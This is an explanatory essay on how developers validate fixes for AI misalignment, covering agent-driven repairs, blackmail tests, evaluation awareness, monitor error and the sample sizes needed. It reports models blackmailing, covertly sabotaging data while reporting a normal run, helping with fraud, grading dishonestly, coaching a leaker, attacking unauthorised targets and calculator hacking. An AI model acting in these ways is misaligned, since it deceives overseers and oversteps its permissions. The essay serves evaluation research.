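*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment that used several layers of testing. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair ten well-known failures in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

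For each failure, some agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method in a short paper before seeing any result and submitted the code to an AI monitor, which rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. Each agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it on a leaderboard that all five could read.

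The agents tried to raise the score on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any one share is zero. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%.

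The researchers never told the agents about one further benchmark, which they used to choose among the leading methods. They then applied the chosen method to a larger model and audited the result with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and tries to draw out the bad behaviour over one, three or five turns. A judge model scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Nobody had used the audits to select anything, so they served as the final test.

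The table gives Chen and colleagues' results on the benchmarks the agents were optimising, along with the hidden benchmark and the size of the larger model.

| Failure | Gap closed | What the hidden benchmark contained | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text adventure games | 2 times |
| Deception under pressure | 82% | A different incentive to deceive | 4.5 times |
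| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | Attacks on an agent that uses tools | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks (giving in to disguised harmful requests) | 67% | An unseen family of jailbreaks | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | 60% | Stories about two people, with new occupations | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Another part of a benchmark already in use | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | 41% | Other games from a benchmark already in use | 4.7 times |
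| Hallucination (claims that the source does not support) | 40% | Checking summaries | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | 26% | False premises, with pushback over several turns | 2 times |

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods also worked on the larger models, and did better than no training in almost every set of audits. These results are much stronger evidence than the scores in the second column alone. The evidence is weaker for privacy and power seeking than for prompt injection, because their hidden tests came from benchmarks that the agents were already optimising.

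The audits also give some idea of how much benchmark scores overstate a fix. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard, 100 times each. On prompt injection, the audit score fell from 8.7 for the untrained model to 2.1 for the winning method, close to a perfect 1. On deception, it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, although the winner had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. The winner did no better than a method from the middle of the leaderboard, which scored 5.4. The gains between the middle and the top of the leaderboard may have come from fitting the benchmarks without changing the behaviour, though the researchers consider four methods per failure too few to settle this.

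All ten chosen methods also lowered the score for following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They still passed the check on general ability, because a method failed only if the drop was statistically clear, which meant roughly 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain why all ten scores fell.

### One benchmark is not enough

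Chen and colleagues also asked a team of agents to repair a model's vulnerability to prompt injection using a single benchmark instead of a variety. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, and somebody with no other test would have dated the fix to the day of that result. On two benchmarks that the agents had not seen, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so on the second the repaired model was worse than the original.

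The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams, each optimising a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. When the researchers tried each team's winning method on its held-out tests, the average change was close to zero for all three teams.

Some methods in the jailbreak experiment overcorrected, like an assistant that criticises every plan. A model can resist all jailbreaks by refusing nearly everything, so the researchers rejected methods that made it refuse too many harmless requests. On the jailbreak benchmark, the rejected methods had closed 95% of the gap on average, against 43% for the accepted ones, so choosing by that benchmark alone would have favoured methods that refused too much. The most extreme model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum was 58%.

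The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. Only one cheat, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three of a leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

### When making the fix takes hours

The study also asked 28 researchers with AI safety experience to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. For repair latency, it matters more that a search of at most two days produced a fix that passed a hidden test.

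The agents may be able to do something similar for much larger models. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. In this trial, however, the fix was selected using scores from Petri audits, so the audits could no longer serve as an independent test of it.

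If such results hold up, making the fix will often be a small part of the repair time. Anthropic took at least 182 days to find the January 2026 break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. If a 48-hour search for a fix had followed, it would have been about 1% of the total, and doubling the agents' speed would have saved one day. Finding the failure sooner or validating the fix faster would save far more time.

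The agents also started with a set of good benchmarks, which usually don't exist for a new failure. The researchers had checked about 25 questions and 25 answers by hand from each candidate benchmark before accepting it. If someone has to build several such benchmarks first and keep at least one hidden, the repair time should include that work.

Chen and colleagues list other limits. Their tests are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use. They did not check whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a serious gap because a company would normally continue training. They measured side effects only on mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. They also expect some failures to appear only when agents work for days, and testing hundreds of fixes for such a failure would take longer than a weekend.

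### The blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from many developers sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario. In one version, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, but every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a perfect score. By that measure, the fix came about five months after the release of Opus 4 in May.

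The details make the perfect scores harder to interpret. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), the longer technical account, describes how the company first trained against the test itself. Staff used Claude to generate thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then trained Sonnet 4 on examples in which the AI resisted. The table shows how often the model misbehaved afterwards, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

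| Additional training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Near copies of the tests, in which the AI resists | 15% |
| Near copies in which it also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | About 1% |
| Conversations in which it advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

The last two rows are very different as evidence, although they look equally good. Training on near copies did not reduce misbehaviour in a held-out set of automated audits. Training on the advice conversations did, although they contained 28 times less data than the largest set of near copies and no scenario in which the AI itself was tempted. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near copies is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without substantially reducing it. This is a plain case of symptom suppression. The researchers still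 think it sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak.

Two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had trained on the near copies. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, so Anthropic could have dated the fix to September 2025, when it released that model. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on the near copies, so the evidence for a broader fix begins with Opus 4.5 in November. Outsiders learned of the difference between the two models in May 2026.

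Anthropic now attributes the blackmail mainly to a gap in its safety training, which was almost entirely chat and hardly covered models that act through tools. The researchers believe that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Two results make this explanation plausible, though they don't show that the cause is gone. Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

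Publishing a test also makes it less informative about later models. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training predated the blackmail report, so those models could not have been trained on accounts of the scenario. Later models may have been, which makes a perfect score from them slightly weaker evidence of a fix.

### Different failures a year later

If Anthropic had fixed only blackmail, other failures of the same general kind should still turn up. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, went looking for them in simulated workplaces, using models from six developers. They found four:

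- *Covert sabotage.* Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment, secretly replaced some of its data with zeros and reported a normal run. It sabotaged the work covertly in 11 of 20 runs. Eleven other models did so once in 220 runs.
- *Help with fraud.* Models altered company records to hide a founder's payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 did this in all 20 runs and Opus 4.8 in one.
- *Dishonest grading.* Claude models gave a false verdict on another model's behaviour when they had learned that an accurate verdict would be used to train that behaviour away.
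- *Coaching a leaker.* Opus 4.5, blocked from sending confidential safety results outside the company, supplied a hesitant employee with evidence and helped her word a post in a channel that researchers at other organisations could read.

These results don't prove that the blackmail fix failed. No Claude model covertly sabotaged the experiment, and most did fairly well on the fraud test, as one would expect if the better training had generalised to some extent. But the broader problem of AI agents acting against the people they work for had clearly not been solved, despite a perfect score on the test for blackmail, its best-known example.

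The rates are rough. The researchers searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so a model may have a low rate only because they didn't find the situations where it fails. Zero failures in 20 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%.

The dishonest grading matters most for validation, because many tests of a fix depend on a model grader. Lynch and colleagues gave the graders transcripts in which a model had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the model had complied. Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of cases when told that a "non-compliant" label would be used to discourage such refusals, and in 3% when the researchers reversed the consequence. Stricter definitions of the labels greatly reduced the errors, but several models then often declined to give a label. The transcripts concerned surveillance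 and the welfare of AI systems, which Claude models seem to care about, so the bias may be much smaller elsewhere. Still, people who validate a fix with a model grader have good reason not to tell it what will happen to the model it is grading, and to check a sample of its grades themselves.

### When the model recognises the test

A held-out evaluation can be misleading even if no developer has trained on anything like it. A model that recognises it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may behave better, or sometimes worse, than it would in real use. OpenAI advises treating a test in which a model reasons about how it will be graded much like one the model saw in training, since in both cases the score may not reflect its usual behaviour.

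In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model against *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. They taught it to reason about written rules before acting. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in tests unlike its training. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes it is not being tested.

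Anthropic has since measured such an effect on the blackmail test. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Suppressing these representations can have other effects, so 7% may not be the model's actual rate when it doesn't suspect a test. That is still far below Opus 4's 96%, which suggests that the training did more than teach the model to recognize the test.

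### GPT-6 Astra's perfect score

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test based on the incident. It took some of the hardest problems from the hacking benchmark ExploitGym and planted a second copy of the flag in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. A model that kept failing at the real task could cheat by going after the planted copy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of 3 September, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol went outside its permitted target in 48% of cases and the new model in none. OpenAI published this passing result 45 days after 20 July, when it connected the break-in with its own agents.

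Critics doubted that it was a fix. Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the break-in. He was not encouraged that specific misbehaviours had fallen from a high rate to almost zero, because to him this looked like "whack-a-mole" rather than a repair of the underlying drives.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo, which tested a nearly final version of the model for three days in six environments. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning included a mention of being tested. At the next level down, the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

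Apollo's concern was about its own tests, but it also applies to the planted-flag test. OpenAI found that its models reasoned about grading far more in that test than in simulated everyday work. Astra mostly considered whether the task was deliberately impossible, which is not quite the same as recognizing the trap.

OpenAI revised the card on 9 September to answer such doubts. It said it had not built training environments with planted flags specifically to target this test or reproduce the incident. It had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and the test measured whether the effect of that training carried over. OpenAI also pointed to two tests it built after Astra's training had ended. It conceded that a rate of zero on two planted services is weak evidence about other tasks, and that the results have to be interpreted in light of the model's awareness of tests.

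OpenAI's account, if right, rebuts the charge that it trained Astra specifically for this test. The scores on other tests are better evidence of whether the fix is broad.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the planted flag | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tries to get around a refusal by an automatic reviewer (built after training) | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access barrier (built after training) | 64% | 19% |
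| Causes an unintended outcome in office tasks, without extra safeguards | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsifies data in Apollo's simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Attacks outside targets in AISI's simulation | – | 12% |

(The card's 55.4% for the planted flag is higher than the 48% in the announcement. A slightly updated version of the test later gave 59.6%. Astra scored zero each time.)

A patch for one test would not have produced such large improvements on tests that did not yet exist, so Greenblatt's description seems too harsh for the pattern as a whole. But if the fix had removed the cause, the rate on the warnings should not still be 19%. The AISI result is also awkward for OpenAI, because the simulation was close to what happened in July: a hard hacking task in which the internet seemed to be open by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions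 ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in only 2 of 500 runs.

Evaluation awareness complicates this bad result as much as the good ones. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, sometimes correctly spotting mistakes in it, and might have behaved better if it had believed the targets were real. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. Neither the zero nor the 12% can be taken as a rate for real use. The tests support the claim that Astra oversteps its limits much less often than Sol in many situations, but they don't show that the failure ended on any particular date.

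### Confirming a fix on fresh scenarios

One proposed stricter standard is to confirm every fix on randomised scenarios created after the repaired model is frozen. Before freezing it, the developer states the failure and the acceptable rate. Somebody, preferably outside the team that made the fix, then generates scenarios with randomly chosen settings, tools and temptations. The developer cannot fit the model to scenarios that don't exist yet, and after the test it can discard them and generate new ones for the next model. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in such scenarios is below 1%, the model would have to pass about 300 of them without a failure.

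Some evaluations already include parts of a held-out test. The Petri audits in Chen and colleagues' study used newly invented scenarios. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests of Astra, half the prompts came from an attacking model that had produced none of the training data. The replays of Anthropic's incidents were much narrower because each began from one fixed transcript.

Random scenarios still share features because they all come from the same generator. If every scenario contains a planted flag, for example, a model can learn about planted flags in general. A team that repairs successive models against the same generator will also gradually fit its fixes to that generator. The generator therefore needs replacing from time to time, like any other held-out test.

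Randomising the details also doesn't address evaluation awareness if all the scenarios look artificial. A partial check is to run each scenario twice, once normally and once with the model's internal signs of awareness suppressed, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. A large gap between the two failure rates would be a strong reason to keep the case open, but a small gap would be only mildly reassuring, because researchers can suppress only the signs they have found.

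## Failure rates in real use

To measure how often a model fails for users, and not just on prompts a tester chose, a developer has to examine real conversations. It can draw a random sample, run the same model grader over every conversation in it, and calculate the share that the grader flags. Doing this before and after a fix, with the same grader and sampling method, gives comparable failure rates in real use for the two periods.

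Social media companies do something similar. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate what share of views went to content that broke a given policy. The system doesn't rely on users' reports, because people under-report many harms and sometimes want the content in question. The measured share correlated only weakly with confirmed reports.

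Violations are rare, so Pinterest's system samples widely viewed and suspicious-looking items more often, then gives them less weight in the estimate. An item that was ten times as likely to enter the sample counts a tenth as much in the total. The estimate stays unbiased, and the grader sees more violations for the same effort. An AI company could sample its conversations the same way.

### Flattery and deception in ChatGPT's traffic

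OpenAI's accounts of the April 2025 rollback of the sycophantic GPT-4o gave no test result for a repaired model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (7 August 2025) reports offline and online results for the successor. The offline test used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower "thinking" version 0.040. The online measurement used a random sample of replies to real users in early A/B tests. The main GPT-5 model's rate of sycophancy was 69% lower than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% lower for paying users. Its offline score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's, so the two methods agree well.

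If this counts as validation, it came 102 days after OpenAI concluded that the April update was unacceptable. But OpenAI published only the relative fall in sycophancy, so outsiders can't tell whether the remaining rate is one reply in ten or one in a thousand. It compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not the April version, and called the online figures preliminary. It had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the grader that measured the result resembled the one that gave the reward, the model may partly have learned to produce replies which that grader scores well.

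Offline and online results can also point in opposite directions. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives these rates of deception, meaning replies that misrepresent what the model did or thought:

| Where OpenAI measured deception | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had produced deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
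| Questions about a missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Questions about a missing image, lenient format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Questions that need a browser, with the browser broken | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

A team that had only the missing-image test would have concluded that the new model was far worse. OpenAI found that part of the rise in failures came from prompts with instructions such as "Only output an integer", which GPT-5.2 obeyed even though it had no image to read. Such prompts are presumably a small part of ChatGPT's traffic, but the fall to 1.6% is irrelevant to a customer whose software sends thousands of them a day.

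A low failure rate does not necessarily last. OpenAI's monitor flagged about 4.8% of replies from o3 as deceptive and 2.1% from GPT-5 Thinking, so deception in real traffic seemed to have more than halved by August 2025. For GPT-5.1, released that November, the share rose to 7.7%. The samples differed somewhat between releases, but the rise is large enough that anyone who had considered the problem fixed in August would have had to reconsider three months later.

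### What can distort the count

The grader makes mistakes. Suppose that the true failure rate is θ, that the grader catches a share r of the real failures, and that it wrongly flags a share f of the good replies. Then

$$\text{measured rate} = r\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

When a failure is rare, false alarms distort the measured rate more than missed violations do, because there are so many good replies to flag by mistake. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, one item in 1,000 is a real violation and the grader wrongly flags one good item in 1,000, so about half of the items it flags are false alarms. Missing a tenth of the real violations would lower the measured rate by at most a tenth.

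Solving the equation for θ gives a standard correction, the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for AI graders:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{r - f}$$

To use it, a developer needs r and f, which normally come from hand-labelled conversations that should resemble the real ones. OpenAI reports that its deception monitor had a precision of 81% (the share of its flags that were right) and a recall of 84% (this is r) on an internal test set of deceptive and honest conversations. If half of that set was deceptive, the monitor wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest conversations. In real traffic it flagged only 2.1% of all GPT-5's replies, so its false-positive rate (f) there must have been far lower. The 81% precision therefore can't be assumed to hold in real traffic, and a better estimate would require knowing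 what share of the test set was deceptive, which OpenAI did not publish.

The correction also fails if the grader is too weak. In *Catching One in Five*, an AI judge for customer-service-style agents caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns.

In one batch the judge flagged nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that a 0% result like this puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels. When a judge does little better than chance, r − f is close to zero, and dividing by it makes the estimate very unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that reusing old values of r and f for a new model assumes the judge makes the same mistakes on both models. This matters especially for repairs, because a retrained model may fail in subtler ways that the judge misses, and the rate will then appear to have fallen further than it has.

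The sample may leave out the conversations where the failure happens. OpenAI's largest study of this kind excluded business customers, API users, its coding agent Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve its models.

Changes in user behavior can also affect the failure rate, even if the model stays the same. After press reports about a flattering chatbot, some people will try to provoke the flattery and others will stop asking for its opinion. A fix is also often released as part of a new model, which attracts new users and harder tasks. A before-and-after comparison then mixes the effect of the fix with the effects of everything else that changed at the same time.

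### Replaying old conversations with a new model

One way to hold the users constant is to give the old and new models the same conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take a real conversation with the current model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Graders check that reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate automated audit looks for new ones. The share of bad replies is a forecast of the rate after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same graders on its real traffic and compare the result with the forecast.

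The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hate speech to lying about tools. The replays also largely avoided the problem of evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and at least 98.9% of each set of traditional tests.

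The team made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcomes; those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. It registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

The headline result compares the replays with OpenAI's usual method, which tests models on *challenging prompts*, real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts.

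Thirteen cases is a small sample, and three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model failed the prompts on that topic, so they could not predict any change. Without those three cases, the score is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10 for the challenging prompts. The extremism rates were also tiny. A rate of 2.0 per 100,000 is about four conversations in a sample of 200,000.

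The replays did less well against a simpler baseline, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The preregistered measure penalised each forecast according to how improbable it made the observed count. By this measure, the replays beat the baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but their average penalty was slightly higher (p = 0.66 in a test of whether they were better). They did worst relative to the baseline on fabricated facts, where they forecast 127 per 100,000 replies, while the previous model's rate was 268 and GPT-5.4's turned out to be 322.

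Williams and colleagues note that many rates barely changed between the two models, so a forecast of "no change" is hard to beat. Where the rate did change by a factor of 1.5 or more, the replays were closer than that forecast in 8 of 11 cases. This is encouraging for repairs, which are supposed to cause large changes. But developers don't know before the release which rates will change that much, so if the replays forecast a large fall, they cannot tell whether it is real or an error in the simulation.

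OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 7 or 15. The worst errors were more than ten times as large.

### Calculator hacking

The worst GPT-5.4 forecast concerned *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in this traffic.

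| Date | Event | Rate per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | The sample of GPT-5.1 traffic begins, so onset is no later than this | Probably above 322 |
| 11 December 2025 | The sample of GPT-5.2 traffic begins, and runs to the end of January | 11.0 |
| By 20 April 2026 | The team fixes its final forecast for GPT-5.4 | 1.7 (forecast) |
| 12–26 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 traffic | 35.2 |
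| 21 April 2026 | The team first looks at the GPT-5.4 results | – |
| 16 June 2026 | OpenAI publishes the study | – |

The first rate is inferred from OpenAI's statement that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the comparison, which puts it above the 322 for fabricated facts in GPT-5.4. The date of discovery is also uncertain. The study took its categories of misalignment, with small refinements, from a list that OpenAI's researchers published in December 2025, so those researchers probably knew of the behaviour within seven weeks of its appearance. According to Williams and colleagues, an audit of replays would have found it before the release, but they established this only afterwards.

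The study doesn't describe any repair, so it is unclear whether OpenAI trained against calculator hacking or the rate fell for some other reason. The rate fell at least 29-fold, to 11.0, 29 days after the GPT-5.1 sample began. Most people judging by the rate in real use would have called that a fix.

The rate then tripled in GPT-5.4, from roughly 22 in 200,000 to roughly 246 in 700,000, a difference far too large to be chance. The forecast was for a fall to 1.7 per 100,000, so it was wrong about the direction and too low by a factor of 21. A team that had relied on it would have reported further progress while the failure was becoming more common.

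To find the source of the error, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's conversations using GPT-5.4 itself. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rate. They concluded that the error came mainly from differences between the simulation and the live service, not from users bringing new kinds of conversation. They suspect their sampling pipeline, which differed from ChatGPT's, and have since changed it. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

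Failures that involve tools are hard to simulate because what a tool returns depends on the state of the outside world. For coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the tools and gave it access to the original conversation, the code at the time and records of earlier tool calls. A model asked to pick the real run from a pair then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Before the simulator had this access, the figure was 11.6%.

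Failure rates also can't explain why calculator hacking returned. The original cause may have survived in a weaker form through GPT-5.2, or new training may have produced the same behavior in a different way.

### A check with public conversations

Outsiders without access to OpenAI's logs can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared with their users' consent. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with the rates in real traffic.

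The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, which is better than one might expect from such old conversations. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its rate in real use, although the models in the original conversations did not tend to do this. An outside group with the same data could therefore have found the failure on release day, if it had thought to look for it.

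For six kinds of misbehaviour linked to tools and longer tasks, such as false claims to have finished the work, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few situations where these failures could occur. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which some of the graders rely on. Removing this reasoning raised the average error for misalignment only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the forecasts for concealed uncertainty got about three times worse.

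This is accurate enough to detect that a failure has become a hundred times rarer, but not to confirm that a fix has halved its rate.

### How many conversations a validation needs

Suppose that a developer checks n replies after a repair and finds no failures. If the true rate is p and the replies are independent, the probability of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the developer needs n to be large enough that this probability is only 5%:

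$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Bounding a rate at 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 replies with no failures. Sheahan and Carroll use the same arithmetic to show that their 100,000 conversations give a 95% chance of catching at least one example of a failure that occurs in 0.003% of replies.

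The rule applies only if the sample contains no failures. A single failure raises the required sample size from 3/p to about 4.7/p. Very rare failures require impractically large samples. A sample of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and relies instead on deliberate attempts to provoke them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* proposes sampling harmful outputs more often and then correcting for the bias. This method estimates the risk for a given prompt, so testers still have to find the risky prompts.

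Showing that a rate has *fallen* takes more data than showing that it is low. Suppose that a developer wants to confirm that a repair has halved calculator hacking from GPT-5.4's rate of 35.2 per 100,000 to 17.6. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction if nothing has changed. The number of replies needed in each sample, one from before the repair and one from after, is

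$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx 134{,}000$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. The developer would expect to find about 47 failures in the first sample and 24 in the second. For any rare failure, confirming a halving takes roughly 47/p₁ replies in each sample.

How long this takes depends on how many replies the developer can collect and grade in a day. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sample came to about 50,000 replies a day. The table assumes logs from before the repair already exist, so only the second sample takes time.

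| Replies graded per day | No failures, rate below 35.2 per 100,000 (8,500 replies) | Halving from 35.2 per 100,000 (134,000) | No failures, rate below 1 per 100,000 (300,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 days | 134 days | 300 days |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 14 days | 30 days |
| 50,000 | Under 1 day | 3 days | 6 days |
| 1,000,000 | Under 1 day | Under 1 day | Under 1 day |

A small company can therefore have a long repair latency just because it has few users. If it repaired a failure in an afternoon and then needed 134 days to show that the rate had halved, the delay would not be evidence about its engineers. Replaying old conversations avoids the wait, but it is subject to the errors that made the calculator-hacking forecast inaccurate.

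A large company may be tempted to declare a fix successful after a few hours of data. Statistical formulas account for chance, but not for changes in what users ask. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of that variation. A company still needs a few weeks of data, even if it can collect a million replies in one morning.

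### False alarms set a floor

These sample sizes assume a perfect grader. A grader might instead catch every case of calculator hacking but also wrongly flag 20 good replies in 100,000. A repair that halves the true rate would then lower the measured rate from about 55 to about 38 per 100,000, a fall of only 32%. Confirming that fall would take about 235,000 replies in each sample instead of 134,000.

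Even if the repair removed the failure completely, this grader would still report a rate of 20 per 100,000 replies because of false alarms. The rule of three would be useless below that level because it requires a sample with no recorded failures, and a sample of 15,000 replies has a 95% chance of containing at least one false alarm.

The developer could subtract the false alarms with the Rogan–Gladen formula, but would first have to know their rate accurately. To measure a rate of 20 per 100,000 to within about 10% (one standard error), people would have to label some 500,000 good replies by hand. Reading only the replies that the grader flagged would be much easier, because there would be only 50 to 75 of them in a sample of 134,000. Pinterest does something like this when its measured rate jumps. According to Dobi and colleagues, the system relabels the same items, and experts review the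 flagged items that affect the estimate most before anybody accepts the rise as real.

Reading the flagged replies doesn't reveal failures that the grader missed. If the grader catches only a fifth of failures, 300,000 replies without a flag mean only that the failure rate is below 5 per 100,000, rather than below 1 per 100,000. Even that estimate requires someone to have measured the grader's catch rate by hand, on replies from the repaired model.

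### Retests by outsiders

Outsiders usually can't sample a company's traffic to check an announced fix, but they can try to make the product fail again. For example, after xAI restricted image editing in its chatbot Grok in January 2026, reporters could check the restrictions by asking for the kinds of edits xAI had ruled out.

Suppose reporters make 50 forbidden requests. If five succeed, they disprove any claim that the product no longer does this, without a grader or statistical model. They also show that the failure was still open that day, which gives a minimum repair time that doesn't depend on the company's records. If none succeed, the rule of three shows only that fewer than about 6% of such requests get through.

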